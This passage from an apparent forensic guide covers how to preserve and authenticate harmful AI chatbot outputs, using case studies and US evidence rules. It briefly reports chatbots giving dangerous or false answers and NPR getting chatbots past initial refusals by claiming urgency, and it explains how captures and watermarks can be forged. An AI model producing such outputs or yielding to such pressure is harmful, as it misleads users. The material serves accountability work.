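The toothache example shows how much damage such a bug could do. In the earlier calculation, "two" scored 10, "one" scored 5 and "twenty" scored 3, and "twenty" appeared about once in 1,100 answers. If the software can't choose "two", the odds of "one" against "twenty" are e² to 1, and "twenty" appears about once in eight answers, even though the weights are the same. An investigator who later ran the preserved weights on repaired software would find a rare error and could wrongly conclude that the user had been very unlucky.

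### What to record and what to freeze

An investigator who finds a harmful answer should record these details about the version on the same day:

- the exact model ID in the request and in the response, or in an app, the name on the menu, the reasoning setting and the type of account
- the company that ran the model, and the cloud platform if there was one
- the time, including the time zone
- copies of the release notes and model documentation, since companies edit them
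- the model's retirement date, if the company has announced one
- about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 fixed questions, as a baseline for detecting later changes
- for an open-weight model that the investigator runs, a hash of the weights

The company should copy the system before it repairs anything. It can then withdraw the faulty version from the public immediately and keep the copy for investigators, although some laws restrict changes to a system after a serious incident. The copy should include the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules, sampling settings and exact serving software, with a note of the hardware. A search index changes constantly and may be too large to copy, so the company should at least save the pages that the chatbot retrieved for the reported conversation. It should also save what the chatbot had stored in memory about the user at the time.

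Engineers should then run the copy to check that it reproduces the fault about as often as users saw it. If users were getting "twenty" once in eight answers and the copy gives it once in 1,100, the copy is probably missing the part that caused the fault, and the company should look for that part before deleting anything else.

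## Recording an output from the outside

A user can preserve an AI system's answer, even though only the company can preserve the system itself. A capture is an outsider's record of an output, such as a screenshot or a saved web page. Even after the company has withdrawn the model, a good capture can still prove that the model produced the output. Parts of the evidence can disappear within seconds, so the order of the steps matters.

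### What forensic investigators already do

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), also known as RFC 3227, tells system administrators what to save after a security incident. It advises them to start with whatever will vanish soonest, and calls this sequence the order of volatility. On an ordinary computer, the order runs from the processor's registers and working memory, through temporary files and the disk, to logs on other machines and finally backups.

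The first thing to record for the toothache answer is the text on the screen, because a filter may remove it while the chatbot is still writing, a temporary chat may disappear when the user closes it, and the "regenerate" button replaces the answer with another. The settings and saved memories come next, because the user or the software can change them at any time. A conversation stored in the account usually lasts until somebody deletes it.

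Brezinski and Killalea also advise investigators to collect everything before analyzing any of it. A user who has just read "twenty" should therefore record everything before asking the chatbot whether it is sure, because that question adds text to the conversation and may change the chatbot's memory.

Some of their rules don't suit a chatbot. They recommend a bit-level copy of the disk, which reproduces every 0 and 1 and can include the remains of deleted files. An outsider can't copy the company's server this way, and can only record what it sent to one account at one moment. They also recommend blocking outside connections that could change the evidence. But disconnecting a laptop would cut the user off from the conversation, and the company could still alter or delete its own copy.

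Under ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard for collecting and preserving digital evidence, a second examiner who follows the same procedure should get the same result. A second person can open a stored chatbot conversation and make the same capture, but asking the chatbot again may not produce "twenty". The standard allows for evidence that can't be collected twice, such as the contents of a computer's memory, and relies on a sound, well-documented method in those cases.

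The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) is a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) for people who use online material to investigate war crimes and human rights violations. For evidence that may go to court, it sets a minimum of three items: the page's web address, its HTML source code, and a capture of the full page with the date and time.

The first two items on OHCHR's list, the web address and the source code, are less useful for a private chat. The address normally opens only for the account holder, and the source code often contains the program that loads the conversation rather than the conversation. A shared link and a saved copy of the loaded page work better. The rest of the list applies unchanged, including the collector's name, the computer's IP address, any false identity the collector used, an accurate clock and a hash.

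### Capturing the toothache answer

A tester who suspects that the chatbot gives dangerous doses could work in this order:

1. Start recording the screen before typing anything. Show the date and time, the account type, the model name, the custom instructions and the saved memories. Then open a new chat, ask the question and keep recording until the answer is complete.
2. Scroll through the whole answer and take screenshots. Don't reply, edit the question or press "regenerate".
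3. Reload the page while still recording, then open the same chat on a second device. Skip this step in a temporary chat, which a reload may erase.
4. Save the whole conversation from its first message, with any uploaded files and any web pages the chatbot cited.
5. Create a shared link, and ask somebody else to open it and make their own capture.
6. Request an export of the account's data, and keep the file exactly as it arrives.
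7. Save the shared page in a web archive.
8. Compute a SHA-256 hash of every file and put the hashes in a list.
9. Send the hash of that list to an independent timestamping service.
10. Write down who receives each file, when and how.

Most ordinary users will not have been recording when the answer appeared, so they should start as soon as they notice it and continue from step 2. Anyone who has already taken the tablets should call a doctor or a poison center before doing any of this.

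Filming the screen with a second phone is better than recording it on the same device. Brezinski and Killalea warn against saving an investigator's transcript on a device that is evidence, because every new file changes the device. They also ask investigators to note the difference between the device's clock and UTC, the international reference time. An answer that appeared at 9:04 p.m. in London in July appeared at 20:04 UTC. A company that searches its log for 21:04 UTC may wrongly conclude that the conversation never happened.

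The hash in step 8 should come from the original file, because many messaging apps compress videos before sending them, which changes the hash even though the video looks the same. For the timestamp in step 9, a service that follows the widely used standard RFC 3161 receives only the hash, adds the current time and signs both. This proves that the files existed by then, provided that the service's clock and signing key are trustworthy. It doesn't prove that the answer is genuine, or when the chatbot wrote it. But if the timestamp is from the same evening, the user can't have invented the answer weeks later after reading about similar failures in the news.

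The notes in step 10 are the chain of custody. Brezinski and Killalea want them to cover who found, collected, examined and held the evidence, how they stored it, and how it changed hands, including shipping numbers. A typical entry might record that the user uploaded the video to a newspaper at 21:40 UTC and that a reporter recomputed the hash, which matched. The reporter should then work on a copy. OHCHR recommends keeping the original untouched and separate from the working copies. It also repeats IT experts' usual advice to keep three copies on at least two types of storage, one of them in another location.

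### What each capture proves

| Capture | What it can show | How somebody could fake or lose it | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The text on one screen | Change the page, then take the picture | The user |
| Screen recording | The question, the answer and their order | Use software that changes the page as it loads | The user, though a fake takes more work |
| Shared link | The company's server holds this conversation | The user or the company can delete it | The company |
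| Account export | The text, with times and other details | Edit the file after downloading it | The user, unless somebody else downloads it |
| Signed web archive | What the archiving software received | Give the software an altered page to save | Whoever ran the software and signed the file |
| Witnessed web session | What a named server sent during one session | Collude with the witness | The witness |

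A screenshot is the easiest of these to fake. Desktop browsers include developer tools that let anyone change the text displayed on a page. A user could change "two" to "twenty" and then take a screenshot, which would contain no trace of image editing.

Reloading the page removes a simple edit to the displayed conversation, because the browser fetches the conversation from the company's server again. A browser extension could repeat the edit after every reload, but it would not affect a second device without the extension. A user who controls both devices could still fake the recording with enough effort, so the recording is more convincing if the second device belongs to somebody else.

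Even a genuine capture can mislead. Before recording, the user could save a custom instruction telling the chatbot to answer "twenty" to any question about paracetamol. The chatbot would then give that answer, and every capture in the table would be authentic. Brezinski and Killalea say evidence should be complete, meaning it tells the whole story. For a chatbot, the whole story includes the instructions and memories as well as the conversation.

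An honest user may not know what those memories contain. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unilaterally. Courts may ask for the settings too. Lawler, Hamilton and Niemczura (2025) report in *It's time to address preservation of generative AI prompts and outputs* that a US judge ordered authors who were suing OpenAI to hand over the prompts and account settings behind the examples in their complaint.

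### Shared links, exports and web archives

A shared link is stronger evidence than a screenshot because the company hosts it. If a reporter opens the link on a newsroom computer and finds "twenty", the reporter doesn't have to trust the user's picture. But the link may leave out custom instructions and memories. It will also stop working if the user deletes it or the company ends the feature, so the reporter should capture the page immediately.

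A shared link can also expose private information. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) collected 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to study what private information they exposed. Sharing a question about toothache may do little harm, but the same conversation might mention other illnesses or a child's name. The user can send the link only to the reporter and delete it once the reporter has a good copy. Deleting the link doesn't remove any copy the user has saved in a public archive.

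An account export usually contains more detail than the screen shows. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) examined ChatGPT's export. The export contained HTML and JSON files, both ordinary text formats, and comparing them could reveal additional timestamps and information about shared files. The company can check these specific details against its own records.

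However, unless the company signs its exports, anyone can open the file in a text editor and replace "two" with "twenty" before computing the hash. The user can strengthen the export by filming the download and the hash calculation in one take. An even stronger option is for a lawyer or reporter to sit with the user and download the file directly onto their own computer.

A public web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine fetches the page itself, so anyone who trusts the archive can rely on its copy without taking the user's word for it. The archive can't log in to a private chat, so it needs the shared link. It also sometimes fails on pages that load their text through scripts, so the user should open the archived copy and check that "twenty" is there.

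Investigators can also record an output themselves. Programs such as ArchiveWeb.page save the data that a browser receives while someone uses a site, so they can capture a chat that requires a login. They store the recording in the WACZ format, which includes hashes of its contents and can carry a digital signature. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the archive since the holder of a particular key signed it, but the person who made the archive also controlled the computer and could have altered the data before signing. A signature from an established newspaper or laboratory is therefore more persuasive than one from a key that the user has just created.

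### Adding a witness to the connection

A browser connects to a chatbot through TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains why a saved copy of the encrypted traffic doesn't prove what the chatbot said. The browser and the server share the same secret key, which they use both to encrypt messages and to show that nobody has altered them. The user can therefore write a false answer and give it a valid authentication code. The server doesn't sign the answer in a way that an outsider could check later.

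TLSNotary is software from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. It solves the problem by adding a witness to the connection. TLSNotary's *Introduction* and its other documentation describe a process that would work like this for the toothache question:

1. The user's software and the witness set up the connection together, and each holds only part of the secret key. The user can no longer forge an answer alone.
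2. The user asks the question. To the chatbot's server, the connection looks like any other.
3. The witness signs a cryptographic commitment (which works like a hash) to the messages and the server's identity.
4. The user later reveals some or all of the messages, and anyone can check them against the signed commitment.

The witness learns the time of the session and the length of the messages, but not their text. A reporter who acts as the witness doesn't have to trust anybody else. Anyone else who relies on the result must trust that the witness didn't help the user invent the session. TLSNotary calls a witness that acts on other people's behalf a notary, and suggests requiring signatures from several notaries to make collusion harder.

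The user can hide parts of the messages before sharing them, which protects private details. But the user could also hide an instruction to answer "twenty", so whoever checks the evidence should insist on seeing the whole conversation.

The witness must be present during the session. Somebody who has already received the dangerous answer can still use the method if the conversation is in their account, by opening a new connection with a witness and loading the conversation again. The result would prove that the company's server was still storing "twenty" as the chatbot's answer. That is strong evidence of occurrence if the service doesn't let users edit the chatbot's replies.

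The method requires large uploads. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an expected upload of about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte the user sends and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. A 1 KB request with a 100 KB reply therefore needs about 39 MB. Developers often resend the whole conversation with each new question, so if it has grown to 20 KB, one more question would require about 225 MB.

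The delay is smaller. *VET Your Agent* (2025) measured about 2.93 seconds for a witnessed call to a small Mistral model, against 0.90 seconds for a direct call. TLSNotary also offers a mode that uses less data, in which the witness passes the encrypted traffic between the user and the server, but it relies on an additional assumption about the security of the network route.

TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, so it won't work with a service that accepts only the newer TLS 1.3. Its developers have withdrawn older versions because of a security vulnerability, so an auditor should record the version used. An attestation can identify the company's server but not the model that produced the output.

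A witnessed session also captures only the messages that pass through it, while a real conversation may contain edited questions, regenerated answers and deleted branches. *VCT* (2026) proposes a transcript system that covers all of these. It combines the branches of each conversation into a fingerprint that a third party can use to check a shared excerpt without fully trusting the company's server. The system becomes noticeably slower as accounts grow.

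### What chatbots leave on phones and computers

A device may hold a copy of an answer that the user never thought to save. Police usually look for such traces to find out what a suspect typed. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes how US officials cited a man's questions to ChatGPT when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. An examiner documenting an AI failure also needs the chatbot's replies. Researchers have begun to set out methods for collecting these traces, and the framework in *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude.

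Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, examined six Android companion apps, which offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner. They installed the apps on a virtual phone, exchanged messages and searched the phone's files. They then deleted messages, conversations or whole accounts, depending on what each app allowed, and searched again.

| App | Where the researchers found the conversation | What happened after deletion |
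|---|---|---|
| Replika | Readable database on the phone | The full history remained in crash logs |
| Linky.AI | Readable files on the phone | The app started a new conversation but kept the old one |
| Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI | Readable database on the phone | Deleted messages remained in a separate database log |
| Kindroid | Company's server | The researchers could no longer retrieve it |
| Character.AI | Company's server | Deleted messages no longer appeared, but the company may have kept backups |

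For Kindroid and Character.AI, the researchers found login tokens on the phone and used them to download the conversations from the companies' servers. An examiner would need the account holder's permission or legal authority to do this. Replika's database also contained some of the chatbot's "internal thoughts", which might help explain a harmful answer.

Comeaux and colleagues had full administrator access to their virtual phone, and an ordinary phone blocks most of that access. They didn't test iPhones. A phone's owner with the same access could also edit any readable files, so an examiner should compare the main database with the crash logs and any copy on the server, since a forger might forget to change them all.

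Computers can also keep answers in memory. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues used ChatGPT's Windows app to write an email from an invented bank, then removed the app. They could still find the email's text in the computer's working memory as long as nobody had restarted the machine. This supports Brezinski and Killalea's advice not to shut down a computer before collecting evidence.

The researchers found less information in other places. The Windows registry, a database of settings, still contained traces of the app after it was removed and the computer restarted. The network recording contained the addresses of ChatGPT's servers, but it had to be made while the app was in use. The researchers tested only one computer and did not examine an encrypted disk.

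Disk copying works best when the model runs on the user's computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) compared three programs that run models this way. LM Studio stores its chat history in a folder. Ollama keeps a history of typed commands and a server log. llama.cpp left chat evidence only in the computer's ordinary command history, which would not normally include the model's answer. Ollama and LM Studio also store the model files, so an examiner may be able to recover the exact weights as well as the conversation. According to Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), such programs leave other traces too, including uploaded files, generated files and records of how the user set up the model.

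Phones that run models locally can be harder to examine. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, explains that the apps that run these models clear their logs from storage once the user deletes a conversation, and that no company server has another copy. The researchers therefore recover conversations from the phone's memory.

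### How much to keep

A member of the public doesn't need forensic software. A useful minimum record of the toothache answer would contain:

- a video or overlapping screenshots of the whole conversation, including the question
- the date, time and time zone, with the name of the app, the model and the type of account
- screenshots of the custom instructions and saved memories
- the account export, or a shared link that another person has opened and captured
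- the original files, with a short note of who has received copies

An auditor has time to prepare and should expect the company to challenge the evidence. The auditor's record should also include:

- a continuous video of each test, starting before the question, from a separate camera
- a new test account with no saved memories or custom instructions, and a note of any false name used to open it
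- for tests through a developer interface, every complete request and response, including the IDs
- a signed web archive, and captures by a second person on another device
- hashes of all the files and an independent timestamp from the same day
- a full chain of custody, with the original files stored separately from the working copies
- for the most serious findings, a session with an independent witness
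- the tests that produced a correct answer as well as those that failed

The user and the auditor should keep the chat and leave the account open after saving these files, because the company may need the stored conversation to find the matching entry in its log.

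## When a company disputes the screenshot

Suppose the user with toothache posts a screenshot in which the chatbot recommends twenty tablets, and a reporter asks the company about it. The company might give any of these replies:

- Somebody faked the image.
- The image leaves out part of the answer.
- The company asked the same question and got "two".
- The user tested a different product from the one most people use.

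Each reply calls for different evidence. A hash can help show that nobody has edited the file since a certain date, but it can't answer a complaint that the screenshot shows the wrong product. A reporter who receives a vague denial should therefore ask the company which of these replies it means.

### "The screenshot is fake"

In May 2024, Google brought AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Strange examples spread on social media almost at once. In a statement later that month, Google said that a "very large number" of the screenshots were fakes. It mentioned images of dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and wrote, "Those AI Overviews never appeared."

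Google admitted that other examples were real. One summary answered "How many rocks should I eat?" using a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Readers could not have told the real screenshots from the fakes by how believable they looked, because the real ones were at least as absurd.

Google encouraged anyone who came across fake screenshots to run the search themselves. This was a poor test because Google had already changed the system. In the same statement, it announced more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on which searches would produce a summary.

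"Never appeared" is also a much stronger claim than "we could not find it". To support it, Google would need a complete record of the summaries it had shown and a search that allowed for different wording. Google didn't explain in its statement how it had checked. It may well have been right, since screenshots are easy to fake. An independent reviewer with access to the records could have confirmed the claim, and one reliable capture of any of the three summaries would have disproved it.

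A link hosted by the company can shorten this kind of argument. In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was asking Google's Gemini chatbot homework questions about aging when it replied with a string of insults and the words "Please die." A screenshot of that reply alone would have looked like a hoax, but reporters could read the reply and the questions that led up to it through a shared link on Google's site. Google acknowledged the reply and said it violated its policies. The link alone could not have ruled out that a saved instruction had steered the model toward the insults.

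### "The screenshot is incomplete"

A genuine screenshot can still mislead. If the chatbot wrote "Twenty tablets would be a dangerous overdose", a user could crop the image to show only "Twenty tablets". The part that remains is unaltered, so a forensic examiner might find no signs of editing.

Google raised this kind of objection when the Guardian investigated its health summaries in January 2026. The newspaper showed summaries from its medical searches to charities and medical experts, several of whom found misleading or incorrect advice. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* reports that Google called many of the examples "incomplete screenshots" and said that, from what it could assess, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice.

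One way to test this objection is to ask what the missing text would need to contain to make the visible text harmless. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. The missing text would have had to withdraw that advice or show that it applied to somebody else. A link to a good source further down would not have corrected it.

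Google then removed some of the summaries. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that the investigation had also found false information about liver function tests, which experts called "dangerous" and "alarming". *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Google had disabled summaries for specific searches.

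The removals make the Guardian's account more believable, because Google had less reason to remove summaries that were accurate and complete. But a company may also remove a harmless answer to end bad publicity, so the removals are not an admission. Once Google had disabled a summary, nobody outside the company could rerun the search to see a complete one.

A capture of the whole summary, with every section expanded and every link visible, would have settled most of this argument. If Google had kept the summaries, it could also have settled it by publishing the parts it said were missing.

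### "We could not reproduce it"

Reproducing an error is strong evidence that the system can make it, while failing to reproduce it is weak evidence against the user, as in the toothache case. Google said it had reproduced some of the false summaries that Full Fact reported in Google Lens, an image search tool, in August 2025. This did not confirm the other examples, but Google did not deny them in the reply that Full Fact published.

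Google said that web pages and social media posts had paired matching images with false information, which the summaries repeated. This explanation fits four of the examples, in which the summary repeated a false claim already circulating with the clip. One summary described a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India flight that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025.

Other examples fit less well. Full Fact searched two frames, taken moments apart, from a clip of the video game Arma 3. One summary described a weapon intercepting incoming projectiles, and the other a SpaceX rocket launch. People had shared the clip with the false claim that it showed US forces firing at a Chinese plane, so the rocket launch can't have come from that caption. An investigator would need the pages that Lens retrieved for that search to find out where it came from.

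The two frames also show why an outsider should send the company the exact input. If Full Fact had sent Google only the video, Google's engineers might have searched a slightly different frame, received an unrelated answer and honestly reported that they could not reproduce the error. For a chatbot, the exact input is the full text of the conversation, including typos. The time of the exchange is just as useful, because the company can use it to find the original answer in its log, if it keeps one, instead of trying to regenerate it.

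Search Engine Journal notes that the Guardian's health searches could also return different summaries at different times. When answers vary like this, independent records of the same kind of error from two people are more convincing than a single record, even if the wording differs.

### "You tested the wrong product"

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for the US public radio network NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Much of the evidence came from a study of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that in October, 13.9% of all answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated,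 as were one in three from Anthropic's Claude. One Claude answer gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, objected that the testers had done part of the research through the API, the interface that developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Anthropic did not accuse the testers of inventing these answers. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

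The objection is plausible because the same model can behave differently on Anthropic's website and through the API. Anthropic gives Claude default instructions on its website, whereas developers who use the API can write their own. Aciman said Anthropic had recently updated the website's instructions to improve how Claude responds to requests for voting advice.

The nonprofit ran its comparison internally, and how well its reply answers the objection depends on the details. Suppose it had put 30 questions to each version and got ten wrong answers through the API and six on the website (the numbers are invented). Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so the testers could fairly have called the results comparable, even though the website might have been safer. The comparison would be more convincing if the testers put every question to both versions on the same day and published all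 the answers.

Anthropic also had information that the testers lacked. It could have named the safeguards missing from the API and said whether any would have caught the wrong Michigan deadlines. Retesting the website after the election would be less useful, because Anthropic may have changed the instructions again by then.

Even if Anthropic was right, its objection limits the scope of the finding but doesn't refute it. Other companies build their own products on the API, and people who use those products may get Claude's answers without the website's safeguards. The testers could still report how often Claude failed through the API, as long as they didn't present that rate as what people experience on Claude's own website.

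In a separate test, NPR asked five chatbots for voting recommendations. All five refused at first, but four later supplied lists of candidates, in most cases after NPR told them that the user was "in a hurry". OpenAI objected that this was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is about how common such use is and doesn't challenge the evidence that ChatGPT produced the lists.

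### How a screenshot won a case against Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while looking for a flight. A screenshot shows the chatbot's reply that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

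In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The tribunal relied on Moffatt's screenshot for the chatbot's words but did not have to decide whether the image was genuine. Moffatt had emailed the screenshot to Air Canada in February 2023, and three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The airline denied "each and every" allegation in its formal response but offered no evidence that the chatbot had said anything else.

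That email was probably better proof than any forensic analysis of the image could have been. A user who has captured a harmful answer should send it to the company promptly and ask for a written reply. The first employee to read it may confirm the answer before lawyers become involved.

Air Canada did argue about context, saying that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal replied that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. Google similarly said that its health summaries linked to reputable sources. But the tribunal was considering an airline's description of its own refund policy, and another court might treat a search engine's summary of other people's websites differently.

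The tribunal also drew an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Air Canada was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been but provided no figure, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about 380 dollars each way. A claimant could ask a court to reason the same way about a company that refuses to produce its log of a disputed chat, although the tribunal did not decide that question in *Moffatt*.

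### What US courts require

The British Columbia tribunal may accept evidence that a court would exclude. US federal courts are stricter. Anyone who offers a screenshot must first authenticate it, which under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what they say it is. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes this as a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The trial judge doesn't have to believe that the chatbot answered "twenty", only that a reasonable jury could. The jury then decides how much weight to give the screenshot.

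There are several ways to meet the standard, and these four matter most for a chatbot's answer:

| Rule | What it asks for | How it could work in the toothache case |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | Testimony from a witness with knowledge | The user testifies that the screenshot shows the answer as it appeared |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result | An engineer explains how the company's software records each answer |
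| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate for a record that an electronic system generated | The engineer certifies the log entry instead of testifying |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's written certificate that copied data match the original, usually because the hashes match | An examiner certifies that the video shown in court is identical to the file on the user's phone |

The two certificates mainly save the cost of bringing a witness to court. The party using one must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the evidence. The other side can still argue that the evidence is fake, because a copy can match the original screenshot even if the original was forged.

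The phrase "accurate result" can cause confusion here. An engineer who authenticates a log confirms that the logging software recorded the chatbot's words correctly, not that the words were true, since the user's complaint is that they were false. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's wording mixes up authentication and reliability.

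A company that calls the screenshot fake needs evidence about that screenshot. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defense show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because the demonstration had no connection to the messages in the case. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance that judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists. The company would do better to produce its log of the conversation.

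Furman's committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). It has two steps:

1. The company would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody had fabricated the screenshot with generative AI.
2. The user would then have to convince the judge that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic. The user's own testimony, which is normally enough today, would ordinarily no longer be enough.

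The draft would probably not cover the easiest forgery, which is to edit the text of a web page and take a screenshot. Because this does not involve generative AI, the screenshot would face only the ordinary low standard, while a fake made with an image generator could face the higher one.

The committee is holding the draft back because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

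### Proving that the chatbot said it, and proving that it is true

The user with toothache offers the screenshot to prove that the chatbot wrote "twenty". The user needs other evidence, such as the packet's label or a doctor's testimony, to prove that twenty tablets are dangerous. Similarly, in Moffatt's case, the screenshot showed what the chatbot had promised, and Air Canada's own web page showed that the promise was wrong.

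Different problems arise when a party asks a court to accept an AI system's output as true. Suppose the company runs the user's screenshot through an AI detector, which rates it 95% likely to be fake, and offers that rating as evidence without an expert to explain it. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could show that the detector produced the rating but, as Furman points out, not that the rating was reliable.

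The committee proposed Rule 707 to deal with evidence like this. In the draft of May 2026, the rule would apply when somebody offers the output of an AI system without an expert witness, and the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The company would have to show that the detector's rating:

- would help the jury
- rested on sufficient facts or data
- came from reliable principles and methods
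- reflected a reliable application of those methods to this case

A company that wanted to use a detector's rating of the screenshot would ordinarily need an expert and would have to warn the user in advance. In its draft notes, the committee also tells judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A detector that rated the same screenshot differently on every run could fail on reproducibility.

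Rule 707 would not normally stop the user from showing the chatbot's answer to the jury, because the user is not offering the chatbot as an expert on painkillers. The rule would matter if the user asked a chatbot whether twenty tablets had caused the liver damage and offered its reply as proof.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published its first version for comment in August 2025. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports more than 70 written comments. Some supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May 2026, the committee revised the text but decided not to send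 it forward.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), proposed Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that the Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needs either Rule 707 or the deepfake rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

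## Linking an output to the system that produced it

An undisputed screenshot may still not show which system wrote the answer. Suppose the toothache chatbot belongs to a pharmacy chain that rents its model from an AI developer, and the screenshot shows only the pharmacy's logo. The chain blames the developer's model, but the developer replies that the chain had switched to a competitor's model that week. An investigator can look for a mark that one company's software added to the output, ask both developers to search their stored outputs, or check the text against both models.

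### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for signing it is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. For an AI-generated image, it works roughly like this:

1. The company's software computes a hash of the image.
2. It writes a record that contains the hash and details such as the name of the AI system and the time.
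3. It signs the record with the company's private key and attaches it to the file.
4. Anyone with C2PA software can check the signature, compute the hash again and compare the two.

A valid signature almost always identifies the signer correctly, because nobody can make one without the company's key. If somebody edits the image afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

The usual problem is a missing record. A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's metadata, and many websites and apps discard metadata from uploads. An image without a record could therefore have come from any AI system or from a camera.

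C2PA is little help with an ordinary chat, because plain text has nowhere to attach a record. A chatbot could sign an answer delivered as a PDF, but the signature would not show what the user had asked for. A user could therefore request a PDF containing the sentence "Take twenty tablets", and the company's software would sign it.

### Statistical watermarks

A text watermark needs no attachment because it is a pattern in the choice of words. Google DeepMind's SynthID creates the pattern by holding a tournament between possible next tokens. With only one round, the tournament would work like this:

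1. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give every possible next token a value of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
2. It draws two candidates at random from the model's probabilities.
3. If one candidate has a 1 and the other a 0, it writes the one with the 1. Otherwise it writes either.

To check a text, the company's detector uses the same key to work out the value of each token and takes the average. It doesn't need the model or the user's question. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, because half the tokens have a 1 by chance. For each token of watermarked text, the expected value is:

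expected value = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, so Σ pᵢ² is the chance that both draws produce the same token, which leaves the software nothing to choose between. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the expected value is 0.625. In the toothache example, the most important word, "two", has a probability of about 99.9%, so its expected value is only 0.5005 and it carries almost none of the watermark.

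Detection depends heavily on the text's length. Suppose the expected value averages 0.625 across a text, and the company lets its detector wrongly flag at most 1% of ordinary texts. With this one-round watermark, the detector would catch about 89% of watermarked 200-token texts, but only about 8% of watermarked 20-token texts. SynthID uses many rounds, which makes the pattern stronger, but it still needs enough text.

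A user can remove most of a watermark by translating an answer or asking another chatbot to rephrase it. But if a user only changes "two" to "twenty" in a genuine 400-token answer, just that token and the next few get new values, so the detector still finds the watermark and the forged answer looks authentic. A watermark can therefore show that a system probably wrote most of a text, but not that it wrote a particular word.

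Small edits are supposed to leave the watermark intact. In the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) list word substitution among the ordinary changes that marks should withstand. They also ask companies to measure their detectors' error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, but don't set a maximum. An investigator should therefore ask the company how often its detector is wrong on texts as long as the disputed one.

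### Searching the company's stored outputs

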